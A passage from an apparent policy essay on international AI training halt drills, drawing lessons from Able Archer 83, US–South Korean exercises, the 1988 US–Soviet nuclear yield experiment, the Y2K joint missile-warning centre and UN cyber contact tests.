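The fullest rebuttal is *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article by the historian Simon Miles in the Journal of Cold War Studies. Miles found in the archives of the Soviet Union's allies that officials were interested in the exercise but calm about it. East Germany's defence minister told the country's leader in September that Able Archer would go much as it had in other years. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about it. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network, confident that they would recognise a real order.

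One of the documents, an East German overview, is less useful as evidence about Able Archer because its title refers to Wintex/Cimex, another NATO exercise held that March. The overview shows close knowledge of the script and explains the nuclear phase as a product of the exercise's aims. Miles argues plausibly that Warsaw Pact analysts treated the two exercises as linked, but the overview can't show how anyone reacted to the changes made for the November exercise.

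Miles is more convincing on RYaN. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about the project had not yet been made. RYaN's list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. Soviet leaders would have been very unlikely to start a nuclear war based on a research project that was still unfinished.

Soviet political leaders also didn't behave as if they expected an attack. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting the day after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner. It held none over Able Archer, and its next two meetings after the exercise dealt mainly with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later confirmed that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. Since a pre-emptive strike would have required the Politburo's involvement, this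 is strong evidence that the world was not close to nuclear war, but much weaker evidence about what the air force commanders believed.

Miles explains the air alerts partly as a reminder to Washington that Soviet forces were ready. But according to the board, the Soviets ordered many of the steps to be taken secretly, and secret steps could not have served as a reminder. Miles also dates the end of the alert to 9 November, the day the exercise script turned nuclear, and argues that frightened commanders would not have stood down that day. The board's account instead has flights suspended until 10 November and the alert withdrawn by 11 November, when the exercise finished. If the board's dates are right, Miles's argument fails, though the two accounts may describe different units.

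*The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) argues that a government expecting nuclear war would have put far more than a few air units on alert, as American intelligence analysts had also argued in 1984. The board answered that American intelligence might have missed other preparations. Miles's argument addresses the aircraft in East Germany but not the December report about immediate nuclear use. His article appeared before the Perroots memorandum came out in 2021.

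Both camps cite the same Soviet general, Viktor Yesin of the missile forces. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Yesin said his forces went on combat alert and two of the most senior Soviet commanders constantly monitored the exercise. In another interview, which Miles quotes, he said Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not planning a nuclear strike. Both statements can be true. An officer who thinks an attack very unlikely may still arm some aircraft, because being wrong would be catastrophic.

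That is probably the best reading, though the sources are inconclusive. American intelligence could record what aircraft did but not why. The Eastern European files show what the Soviet Union's allies believed, but the KGB did not always trust those allies. Many Soviet witnesses spoke years later, and much of the Russian archive remains closed. Even the National Security Archive, which has long argued that the danger was real, accepts there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. The State Department's historians call the Soviet motives "unclear".

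### How long the organisers took to find out

NATO's procedure for releasing nuclear weapons would have looked much the same in an exercise as in a real war until the final order, because the exercise was meant to be realistic. Whether or not anyone in Moscow panicked, a realistic rehearsal of a decision resembles the first stage of carrying it out.

The organisers were also slow to learn how the Soviet side had reacted. Perroots saw the first report of an alert on 5 November and advised against raising American readiness, because the evidence was too thin. The board later called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots wondered what would have happened if American aircraft had begun to arm too. The United States learned the extent of the alert two weeks after the exercise ended. Gordievsky's fuller account reached American intelligence in 1985, and the board did not report until 1990.

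Some participants seem never to have learned of the Soviet reaction. When NATO's historian interviewed senior participants in 2006, none remembered anything unusual about it. This may be partly because the version of the 1984 American assessment prepared for NATO allies left out Able Archer and the Soviet response to it, according to Jones and colleagues. The State Department has also removed 15 pages on the episode, including the Perroots memorandum, from its official history, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

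### A stop instead of a strike

An AI halt drill would lack much of what made Able Archer dangerous. If the United States practised stopping its own training runs, China would lose nothing by waiting to see what happened. Even a hostile cut-off of chip supplies would take time to hurt a state that already had large clusters, so its officials could ask for an explanation before reacting.

Like Able Archer, a rehearsal of an AI halt could look like the start of a hostile act. A halt that binds everyone and a halt aimed at one country could begin the same way: officials authenticate a warning, ministers approve a stop, and orders go out to data centres and chip suppliers. A rival that intercepted those orders could not tell whether the next message would lift the restrictions or keep them in place for one customer.

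A rival state would have good reason to suspect a selective halt if the organiser exempted its military clusters or refused to say whether it had any. The organiser could then switch off its well-known commercial sites, invite others to do the same, and keep training elsewhere. Even if the drill was too short for this to matter, the rival could fear that it would set a precedent for who has to stop in a real halt and who doesn't.

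A drill that practises enforcement against outsiders most resembles Able Archer. To rehearse disabling a foreign data centre realistically, an organiser might break into its systems, and that access could outlast the exercise. A real attack might then take only minutes, which would again create pressure to act first. A rival that found the intruders would be unlikely to believe they were only rehearsing, and it might cut connections or retaliate before asking for an explanation.

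Starting Able Archer 83's script at normal readiness let NATO staffs practise the whole climb to war, but it also made the exercise look more like the approach of a real one. A halt drill could start with training already stopped in the scenario and cover only inspection and restarting. That would look less like preparation for a cut-off, but it would skip the orders most likely to go wrong. Including leaders can also make a drill more realistic but more alarming. After Wintex/Cimex in March 1983, American officials wanted more senior people from Washington in such exercises. But according to Miles, the White House kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of Able Archer so that it would plainly be a rehearsal. A halt drill without a president or a party leader would be less alarming, but it could not test whether either would give the order.

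Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account but questions whether Able Archer was a good test of nuclear stability, since Warsaw Pact observers already knew the exercise well. They stayed calm because they had watched earlier versions for years, and because a spy and a radio signal gave them information NATO had not meant to share. Observers of a first halt drill would have no such experience. The organisers could partly compensate by continuing something that a selective halt would have to interrupt, such as chip deliveries to the rival, and letting the rival check throughout the drill that it continued.

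The organisers would also need to see the rival's reaction. Perroots wanted Able Archer moved away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, because the holiday made quiet airfields seem normal and hid the suspension of flights. A national holiday during a halt drill could similarly hide a reaction, such as a rival taking clusters offline to protect them. The organisers should also agree in advance how to respond if they see something alarming, since in 1983 that decision fell to an intelligence officer with an incomplete report.

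## US–South Korean exercises and how North Korea responds

The argument about Able Archer rests on one exercise and about a week of Soviet activity, whereas the United States and South Korea have exercised together regularly since 1976. North Korea, which doesn't attend, calls the drills rehearsals for war. The longer record lets researchers compare North Korea's behavior around the drills with its behavior during the rest of the year. Three studies of Korea and a fourth of joint exercises worldwide reach different conclusions.

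Most of the Korean data comes from two exercises. In Foal Eagle, usually in spring, the allies moved troops and equipment in the field. In Ulchi Focus Lens, in August, headquarters staff fought a simulated war on computers. The August exercise continues as Ulchi Freedom Shield.

### Hostile words and hostile acts

*War Games* (D'Orazio, 2012) counted North Korea's hostile words and hostile acts towards the United States and South Korea in each week from 1998 to 2010. The counts came from a database built by software that read 6.5 million news documents and recorded who did what to whom, and when. Hostile words included threats, demands and protests, and hostile acts ranged from shows of force to fighting. The study then used a regression for count data to compare ordinary weeks with the weeks of an exercise, the two weeks before it and the two weeks after.

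D'Orazio made 12 comparisons, covering two targets, two kinds of behaviour and three periods. Only two showed a statistically significant rise, by a lenient test that allows a 10% chance of a false alarm each time. Hostile acts towards the United States rose during exercises, and hostile acts towards South Korea rose in the two weeks before them. D'Orazio concluded that North Korea does respond to drills, but responds in much the same way to so many other things that a drill week hardly stands out. The allies announce exercises in advance, so North Korea can prepare a routine reply. It puts its forces on alert during drills so often that the main academic database of military disputes leaves those alerts out.

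The detailed results are less reassuring than the conclusion. Both significant rises were in hostile acts, while hostile words barely changed in any period. Both rises occurred around "high-intensity" exercises (field exercises and a few special ones in 2010). When the coefficients are converted into ratios, North Korea's hostile acts towards the United States were about 2.2 times as frequent during these exercises as in ordinary weeks, and its hostile acts towards South Korea were about 2.1 times as frequent in the two weeks before them. During computer exercises and other smaller drills, hostile acts towards the United States rose by about 1%.

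These estimates are imprecise, and the 2.2 could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 3.7. The allies also held the special exercises of 2010 because North Korea had sunk the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, so relations were already terrible. But D'Orazio reports that leaving those exercises out did not change the interpretation. News coverage may explain part of the rise, if journalists pay more attention to Korea during drills, but more coverage should also have raised the count of hostile words, which stayed flat.

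### Relations before and after a drill

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied whether exercises changed overall relations. In *How Provocative Are U.S.-ROK Exercises?*, published in 2016 by Beyond Parallel, the centre's Korea project, they classed relations as positive or negative before and after each spring exercise from 2005 to 2016. Relations stayed as they had been, whether good or bad, which the researchers called a "null effect". Cha, Lee and Lim (2016), in *DPRK provocations and US-ROK Military Exercises*, extended the work to the August exercises and found the same for relations between Washington and Pyongyang.

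In 2007, a round of six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme ended on 22 March, three days before the spring exercise. North Korea fired several short-range missiles in the following months, but it also admitted international inspectors in June and had shut down its main reactor by mid-July. In 2009, when relations were already poor, it expelled American food-aid teams during the exercise and launched a long-range rocket about two weeks after it.

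This method is good at showing that drills don't wreck diplomacy that is otherwise going well. It is much worse at detecting harm in a bad year, because relations that are already "negative" can't be rated any lower. The *Cheonan* sank on 26 March 2010, eight days after the end date that Cha and colleagues give for that year's spring exercise. There is no particular reason to think the exercise caused the sinking, but even if it had, the study would have recorded no effect, because relations would have counted as negative both before and after.

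Beyond Parallel also reported that small provocations became more common after 2009, when the spring exercises grew to several weeks, and more intense after Kim Jong Un took power. Some of the increase in number simply reflects the longer exercises. If North Korea did one hostile thing a week all year, a six-week exercise would contain six and a one-week exercise only one. That can't explain the greater intensity, although Kim was also testing more weapons at other times of year. In an earlier comment, *Exactly How Provocative are U.S.-ROK Military Exercises?*, Cha, Lee and Lim thought some provocation in response to the drills was almost certain but the causal link was unclear. The "null effect" is a finding about diplomacy, so it doesn't prove that the exercises provoke nothing.

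### Threatening drills and allied drills

Bernhardt and Sukin (2021), in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from D'Orazio. Using new data on South Korea's joint exercises and North Korean behaviour, they found that North Korea systematically responds with aggression, both in threats and in actions such as missile and nuclear tests, and that it responds more strongly when an exercise poses a more severe threat. They take this as evidence that North Korea fears the drills. The evidence is fairly good, since a government that only wanted a pretext could protest equally about all of them, but it isn't conclusive, because a more threatening drill also makes a better pretext.

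*Deterrence and Restraint* (Kuo and Blankenship, 2022) studied joint exercises around the world from 1973 to 2003. States that expect trouble may exercise more, which could make drills look more dangerous than they are. Kuo and Blankenship therefore used one model for what leads states to start a conflict and another for whether exercises make conflicts escalate. They found that exercises in general do not escalate conflict and that exercises between formal allies make escalation less likely.

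One theory is that joint drills outside an alliance can embolden the participants. Its proponents cite Georgia, which took part in a 16-country exercise a month before its 2008 war with Russia. An alliance limits what partners can expect from each other and makes their drills easier to interpret. Blankenship (2022), in *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?*, points out that many states exercise together with little prospect of fighting together, so a drill by itself is an ambiguous signal. The United States and South Korea are treaty allies, which puts their exercises in the less dangerous group, but a pattern that holds on average worldwide may not hold for Korea.

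| Study | Exercises | What counts as a response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Orazio | US–South Korean, 1998–2010 | Hostile words and acts in the news, counted weekly | No systematic rise; 2 of 12 comparisons significant |
| Cha and colleagues | US–South Korean, spring and August, 2005–2016 | A change in relations between positive and negative | No effect on US–North Korean relations |
| Bernhardt and Sukin | South Korea's joint exercises | Threats and costly actions such as missile or nuclear tests | Systematic aggression, stronger after more threatening drills |
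| Kuo and Blankenship | Joint exercises worldwide, 1973–2003 | Escalation of conflict between states | No rise in general; a fall when allies exercise together |

### Why the studies disagree

If North Korea fired a missile into the sea during a drill, the launch would count differently in each of the four studies, and all four could be right. Bernhardt and Sukin would count it as a costly response. D'Orazio, who rejected severity scales because nobody can set the weights objectively, would count it as one hostile act, with the same weight as a minor show of force. Cha and colleagues would count it as one negative exchange to set against any positive ones. It would probably not register in the worldwide study unless it made a conflict between the two states worse.

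The studies also cover different drills and years. D'Orazio's main result averages field exercises with computer exercises, which would dilute any effect of the larger ones. The data stop in 2010, before Kim Jong Un came to power, and the worldwide data stop three years before North Korea's first nuclear test. The older studies may understate what North Korea does now, because it has more missiles and so more ways to respond.

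The state of relations at the time of the exercises is also hard to account for. D'Orazio's model adjusts only for a trend over the years, so it does not separate years of negotiation from years of crisis. The CSIS researchers made relations central to their analysis but reduced them to two values. Neither approach adjusts for the season, although the main drills fall in roughly the same months each year and North Korea's own military training may well be seasonal too.

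For anyone planning a halt drill, the disagreement over what counts as a response matters most, because an organiser can tolerate angry statements much more easily than a rival that arms aircraft or cuts off communications. On physical acts, D'Orazio's figures for large exercises are closer to Bernhardt and Sukin's conclusion than the two abstracts suggest. Large field drills probably lead to somewhat more North Korean military activity, and smaller ones probably make little difference. Neither seems to turn good relations into bad ones.

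### Suspending the drills as a bargaining chip

Governments have also tried calling the exercises off. Team Spirit, a Cold War exercise, grew into the largest multinational exercise to that point. D'Orazio writes that at its peak it was almost four times the size of NATO's largest exercise in Europe, and that Kim Il Sung's hands shook with anger when he discussed it with an American visitor in 1993.

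In January 1992 South Korea announced that the allies would skip that year's Team Spirit exercise. North Korea signed an agreement the same month to let international inspectors into its nuclear sites. The inspectors then found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and the allies resumed the exercise in March 1993. Within days, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from having nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The United States then used the exercise as a bargaining chip in the talks that led to the 1994 Agreed Framework, in which North Korea promised to freeze its reactors.

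The exercise was only part of the reason for the 1993 announcement. North Korea also complained about a demand from the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect two undeclared sites, and it might have left the treaty to keep inspectors out even if the allies had not held the exercise. The effect of the 1992 suspension is just as hard to judge, because the United States had recently withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea and the two Koreas were signing agreements with each other.

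The second suspension followed the Singapore summit in June 2018, after which President Trump stopped the large exercises, calling them provocative and expensive. He gave both reasons again after the Hanoi summit, starting with the savings, according to 38 North's *Large-Scale Exercises on the Korean Peninsula* (2019). North Korea launched no missiles for the rest of 2018, but the suspension did not start this lull. The last launch had been in November 2017, and in April 2018 North Korea had declared a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests. It resumed short-range launches in May 2019, after the Hanoi talks had failed. The two leaders' three meetings produced few tangible results, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Scales Back U.S.-South Korean Military Exercises* (2026), and North Korea has since expanded its nuclear programme.

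Two cases can't establish much, particularly when both suspensions came while relations were already improving. Nobody can observe what North Korea would have done if the drills had gone ahead. The cases do suggest why governments are tempted to offer drills in a trade. A government can suspend a drill quickly, without sacrificing much, and restart it later. The other side knows this too, so it has little reason to give up anything permanent in return. But after a year off, restarting a once-routine exercise looks like a deliberate return to hostility, even if its content is the same.

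### The shortened exercise of August 2026

Trump tried again in 2026, the day before Ulchi Freedom Shield was due to begin. According to ABC News' *South Korean and US militaries shorten drills by about half* (2026), the 11-day exercise ended after five days and the allies reduced some of the field training. The part they dropped was reportedly meant to practise counteroffensives, which North Korea especially dislikes.

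Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, said the drills would remain aggressive however short or small they were. The next day North Korea fired about ten short-range ballistic missiles, according to AP's *South Korea says North Korea fires about 10 short-range ballistic missiles* (2026). Yet Kim avoided the usual threats and called relations between Trump and her brother "still excellent". AP took this to mean that North Korea was waiting for a larger concession, which is plausible, since asking for more is the easiest response to a small gesture.

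The gesture was also a poor way to show good faith. Trump complained in the same announcement that the exercises cost too much and that South Korea was not helping in the war against Iran. A president who wanted to save money or punish an ally would have made the same cut, so North Korea could learn little from it about American intentions. The timing was bad too. Andrew Yeo of the Brookings Institution argues in *Trump, Kim, and the Future of Korea* (Byman, Yeo and Patja, 2026) that Kim needs the United States less than in 2018 because Russia and China now support him.

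Cutting a drill also harms the organisers' own readiness. In ABC News' *Drills cut by Trump are central to the US-South Korea alliance* (2026), the South Korean analyst Yang Uk warned that commanders change regularly, so after a year without exercises some would arrive at the next one unfamiliar with the procedures. Ministers and officials change jobs too, and a team that skipped a year of AI halt rehearsals could easily lose the people who knew whom to call.

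### Routine, scale and relations in a halt drill

If D'Orazio is right that North Korea responds routinely to routine exercises, organisers of a halt drill should hold it in the same month each year, with the same steps. A regular schedule would also let them learn how the rival normally behaves around a drill, so they could recognise an unusual reaction. But cancelling or restarting the drill would then become a signal in itself, as it did with Team Spirit.

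In Korea, a larger exercise puts more troops and weapons near the border, so the threat grows with the size. The size of a halt drill may not match the threat it poses. A two-day stop of every American training run would be a very large drill but no danger to China, while a small team practising how to block chip deliveries to Chinese companies would be much more alarming. Bernhardt and Sukin's result about the severity of the threat is therefore a better guide to how rivals would react than any comparison of size.

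A drill is useful as a bargaining chip only if the rival dislikes it. If a rival offered concessions to have an inspected AI halt cancelled, the organisers would learn, even if they refused, that the rival saw the halt as a threat or didn't want the precedent.

The CSIS work suggests holding a first drill when talks are going reasonably well. The drill then probably wouldn't derail them, but one held when relations are poor is unlikely to improve them. Blankenship's point about ambiguity also applies here. A published agreement limiting what the participants may do to outsiders would make the drill easier to interpret, much as an alliance treaty does for a military exercise.

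Other parts of the Korean record don't apply to an AI halt drill. In these exercises, US and South Korean forces rehearse a war against North Korea, and some exercises include practice in crossing into its territory. A halt drill that stopped only the organisers' own AI training would involve nothing comparable. A drill in enforcing a halt on others would be closer to the naval exercises in intercepting weapons shipments, which North Korea has also denounced. North Korea is also an unusual observer because it threatens its neighbours so often that researchers struggle to identify its reaction to any one event.

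The biggest difference between these exercises and a halt drill may be how long a rival takes to respond. D'Orazio looked for responses within two weeks of an exercise, and Cha and colleagues within about three months. A state that feared losing access to chips would probably respond by stockpiling them or funding domestic suppliers, which could take years and might involve no public protest. If a rival stayed quiet for two weeks after a halt drill, the organisers would still not know whether it was preparing to withstand a future halt.

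## Rehearsals that included the rival: nuclear yield tests, the year 2000 bug and UN cyber drills

North Korea sees the allied exercises only from outside, but some rivals have rehearsed together. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, Russian officers joined an American missile-warning centre at the end of 1999, and since 2024 the United Nations has tested a directory of cyber contacts that includes China, Russia and many Western states. If taking part builds confidence, these cases should show it, although, as with the notified exercises in Europe, relations may have improved before the rivals took part.

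### Measuring each other's explosions in 1988

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that before the limit began to apply in 1976, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. This is some evidence for preemptive racing. Both governments later said they were complying, but the US Senate withheld its consent, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

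During the 1980s Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. It estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves they sent through the Earth, using a formula of this kind:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the strength of the seismic signal, q is the size of the explosion in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to earlier American and French tests. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan produces a stronger signal than one of the same size in Nevada. Unless the formula is corrected for this difference, it overestimates the size of Soviet tests. American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. But in 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring agency recommended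 only about half the correction that the data supported, because it wanted to avoid underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations.

The Reagan administration preferred another method, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Visitors can use the method only if the host lets them set up before the test. Near the treaty limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

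American and Soviet weapons laboratory specialists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to settle the dispute by experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. A White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988) dates the agreement to the Washington summit that December. Soviet scientists attended an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists attended a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

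In Nevada, the American method, CORRTEX, measured the explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that American equipment had registered an American violation. But CORRTEX had a 30% margin of error, so the readings were consistent with a legal explosion, and the American negotiator said that neither side had a problem with them. The same readings might well have led to another accusation if a rival had taken them alone.

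The United States let several dozen Soviet scientists onto its main test site, and the Soviet Union told the Americans the sizes of five of its past tests. The visitors came to measure the explosion, not to study the bomb, but the host can't completely separate the two because the bomb's position inside its canister can change the explosion's apparent size by a factor of three or four. An accurate reading therefore requires the host to accept some rules about how it arranges the canister. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to publish the size of the Soviet explosion or the five earlier figures, even though the Soviet government had given permission.

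George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol in June 1990. It gave each side the right to measure the other's tests planned above 50 kilotons, both on site and from seismic stations inside the other's country. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) says the experiment's success led to ratification.

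That probably gives the experiment too much credit, because relations had started to improve earlier. The Soviet Union had stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985. In 1986 it allowed an American campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to help install three seismic stations around its Kazakh test site. Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles at the same summit that launched the experiment. The experiment therefore can't explain why the Soviet Union opened up, but it gave both sides practice with the equipment and the visits before they had to write rules for them. American accusations became milder. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested violations. The experiment may have contributed, but so may the end of the Cold War.

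Van der Vink and Paine suspect a less friendly motive. They argue that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX and would also have helped to police a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX could not do this because it required lowering a cable beside the explosion, which is impossible when the test is secret. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw these limits as "virtues", because time spent on CORRTEX would slow demands for a full ban. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued for the unpublished figures. Gaffney's account is harder to dismiss because he had served in the administration that van der Vink and Paine were criticising. A government that did not want an AI halt could stall in the same way, by asking for one more joint experiment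 before each decision.

### A verification experiment for data centres

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 resembles the inspection part of a live halt drill. Each side set off a nuclear explosion and let the other try to measure its yield. Neither side stopped testing, and an AI version could likewise let frontier training continue. Each government would set aside a cluster and run a mixture of training and ordinary use on it, without telling the other side's inspectors the proportions. The inspectors would estimate how much of the work was training, and the host would then reveal the answer. Both sides would learn how often their methods failed before relying on them in a real halt. They could use an old model that nobody needed to keep secret.

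The inspectors would probably have several imperfect methods, and the seismic work shows how much they could gain by combining them. Suppose that each method is usually right to within a factor of K. If n such methods have unrelated errors, van der Vink and Paine's formula gives the combined uncertainty as:

F = K^(1/√n)

A method accurate to within a factor of 2 might measure a 100-unit training run as anything from 50 to 200 units. If their errors are unrelated, two such methods together are accurate to within a factor of about 1.6, and three to within about 1.5. An inspector who measured a data centre's electricity use would gain little by also measuring its heat, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Records of traffic between the chips would add more. Like a CORRTEX cable, though, all these methods would work only at sites the host had declared.

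### Russian officers in Colorado at the turn of 2000

In the late 1990s, engineers feared that computers which stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. A missile-warning system with this fault might show a false attack or show nothing at all. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had agreed in September 1998 to build a permanent joint warning centre in Russia, but it could not be finished before 2000. In February 1999, Russia accepted an American proposal for a temporary centre in Colorado Springs (Garamone, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, 1999). The Pentagon said that the bug could not cause an accidental launch and that the aim was to reduce the risk of a false alert.

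The following month NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and Russia suspended its cooperation, returning to the plan in September. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* described a room at Peterson Air Force Base with desks, a large video display and a red telephone connected to Russia by a secure line. Testing finished in late November, and the Arms Control Association reported that the staff expected the Russians on 21 December.

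Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). They watched early-warning data from NORAD, the US–Canadian command that tracks aircraft and missiles. If the data showed a launch anywhere, the officers were to consult each other and report to Moscow over the secure line. The Russians worked in the office building, outside NORAD's command post under nearby Cheyenne Mountain, so they saw what the Americans chose to send them.

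Nineteen Russian officers served over the New Year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. The bug caused no false missile warning. American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russian forces were firing in Chechnya, but nobody mistook them for an attack on the United States. Yeltsin also resigned without warning on 31 December and handed control of Russia's nuclear weapons to Vladimir Putin, which was another reason to have an open line between the two militaries that day.

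The two governments cooperated in Colorado even though they had just quarrelled over Yugoslavia and were still arguing about Chechnya. They faced a common danger with a fixed date, and the arrangement would cost little and end within weeks. It is harder to say what the Russians' presence achieved. No false warning appeared, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have believed its officers in Colorado if its own screens had shown incoming missiles.

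The temporary centre also did little to bring about the permanent one. Clinton and Putin signed a detailed agreement in June 2000 for a centre in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News* quotes a description of it as a "near real-time, continuous flow of information" from both countries' sensors. The presidents had chosen this goal in 1998, before anyone proposed the temporary centre in Colorado, so the temporary centre's success can't explain the agreement. The project then stalled over who would pay Russian taxes on the American equipment and who would be liable for accidents. Relations worsened over missile defence and other matters, and neither government pushed hard enough to settle these fairly minor points.

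The permanent centre failed despite its technical value. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who had promoted the idea, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US and Russia nukes*) that the American and Russian systems combined would perform 20% to 70% better than either alone. A short arrangement on an American base had largely avoided questions of tax and liability, but a lasting centre in Moscow could not avoid them, and by then the common deadline had passed.

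The Colorado centre would be a model for a communications test during a live AI halt drill. Chinese officials could sit in the American operations room while companies stopped their training runs, see the same readings as their hosts and telephone Beijing at any time. American officials could do the same in China. Their presence would be useful mainly because each government would believe its own officials more readily than the host.

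Visitors to an AI halt drill would depend more heavily on the host's data than the Russians did in Colorado. Russia could compare what its officers saw there with data from its own radars and satellites. China has no similar way to check whether an American cluster is training a model. Visitors would therefore need some instruments that the host had not supplied, just as Soviet scientists used their own method to estimate the yield of the Nevada explosion.

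### The UN's test messages to cyber contacts

When a cyberattack seems to come from another country, officials may want to ask that country's government about it but not know whom to call. In 2022, UN members agreed to create a directory of national contacts for such incidents, with diplomats to handle political messages and technical staff to handle the details. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) lists the United States and China among the states that hesitated at first, over issues such as cost, sovereignty and overlap with existing networks. Russia had its own proposal, according to the PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*. The directory opened in May 2024 with 92 states (Digital Watch, *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*, 2024), and more than 120 had joined by October 2025 (UNIDIR, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental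 Points of Contact Directory*, 2025).

Every six months the UN's disarmament office runs a ping test, emailing all the contacts on an unannounced date and asking them to confirm receipt within 48 hours. It held the first in June 2024 and the second on 10 December, and a transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) gives the results of the second. Of 281 contacts in 112 states, 179 replied in time (64%), 22 replied late and 67 never replied. The official who presented the figures did not account for the other 13. Every contact replied in 46 states, only some in another 46, and none in the remaining 20.

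The office apologised for holding the test so close to Christmas, but a real emergency could also happen then. If governments answered complaints under the MIRI draft treaty at the same rate, roughly a third would still be unacknowledged after 48 hours, and the treaty's deadline is 36 hours.

In March 2025 the UN added a simulation, which was closer to a tabletop exercise. Contacts joined one of four three-hour online sessions and practised exchanging information about a fictional cyber incident. States that had not yet named a contact could also take part. Turnout figures do not appear to be public.

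China said in December 2024 that it had been among the first to register and had taken part in the ping test (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2024). Russia said its contacts were ready for both tests and exercises (Digital Watch, *Dedicated stakeholder session*, 2024). The United States supported a draft section at one of the UN sessions, according to Digital Watch, but no public record shows whether it answered a ping test or joined the exercise. Outsiders cannot check, because the directory is password-protected and the UN does not name the states that fail to reply.

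When Russia used the directory to send notices about cyber incidents, it found ten contacts that did not work and four technical contacts who lacked the authority to act on the notices. The ping test could not have revealed the lack of authority, because an official without any can still confirm that an email has arrived. Contacts without authority would be a serious problem in a halt, particularly in the United States, where it is unclear who may order AI companies to stop. A useful test would therefore ask for a decision, such as whether the recipient's government would approve a two-hour stop at a named site, and measure how long the answer took.

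Russia and NATO members joined the directory while Russia was at war with Ukraine, so joining did not require good relations either. Members take on very few obligations. China insisted that each government should decide what its contacts could do and which messages they would answer. Other states therefore learn as little about a government's motives from a prompt reply as they do from a notice of a military exercise.

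There is also little sign that the tests have made governments trust each other more. China supported the directory but warned in the same statement that some countries were using confidence-building measures to form "exclusive cliques" and military alliances. Russia did ask for more in July 2026, when it proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a report from a Russian information-security association. That fits the claim that participation builds confidence, but Russia was also pressing for legally binding cyber agreements and may simply want the UN to do more in this field. At the same round of meetings, Argentina argued that the directory would succeed only if states had the confidence to use it when they needed it, which connection tests alone could not ensure, according to the United Nations'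 *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

### How to get a rival into a halt drill

Early in the talks on the directory, several states proposed simulation exercises and ping tests but won little support, according to Dominioni's history. Similar proposals did much better after states had agreed on the directory, because they could present an exercise as a way to make an existing tool work. A government that proposed an "AI halt drill" to Beijing might likewise win little support. It could more easily suggest a test of the AI incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026, and add a question about stopping a training run once messages were getting through.

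A joint experiment on verification could follow. Before it began, the two governments should agree which decision the results would inform and when they would make it. Otherwise, either could use the experiment to delay the decision. They should also agree on what to publish, because other states would have to live with a halt and would want to know how well the methods worked. After 1988, even American seismologists could not get the figures from their own government.

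Governments would find it harder to copy the fixed deadline of the year 2000, which brought Russian officers to Colorado. Nobody knows when the world might need to halt AI training, so a government that finds a joint drill awkward can always suggest waiting another year.

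## Exercises with China present, absent or disinvited

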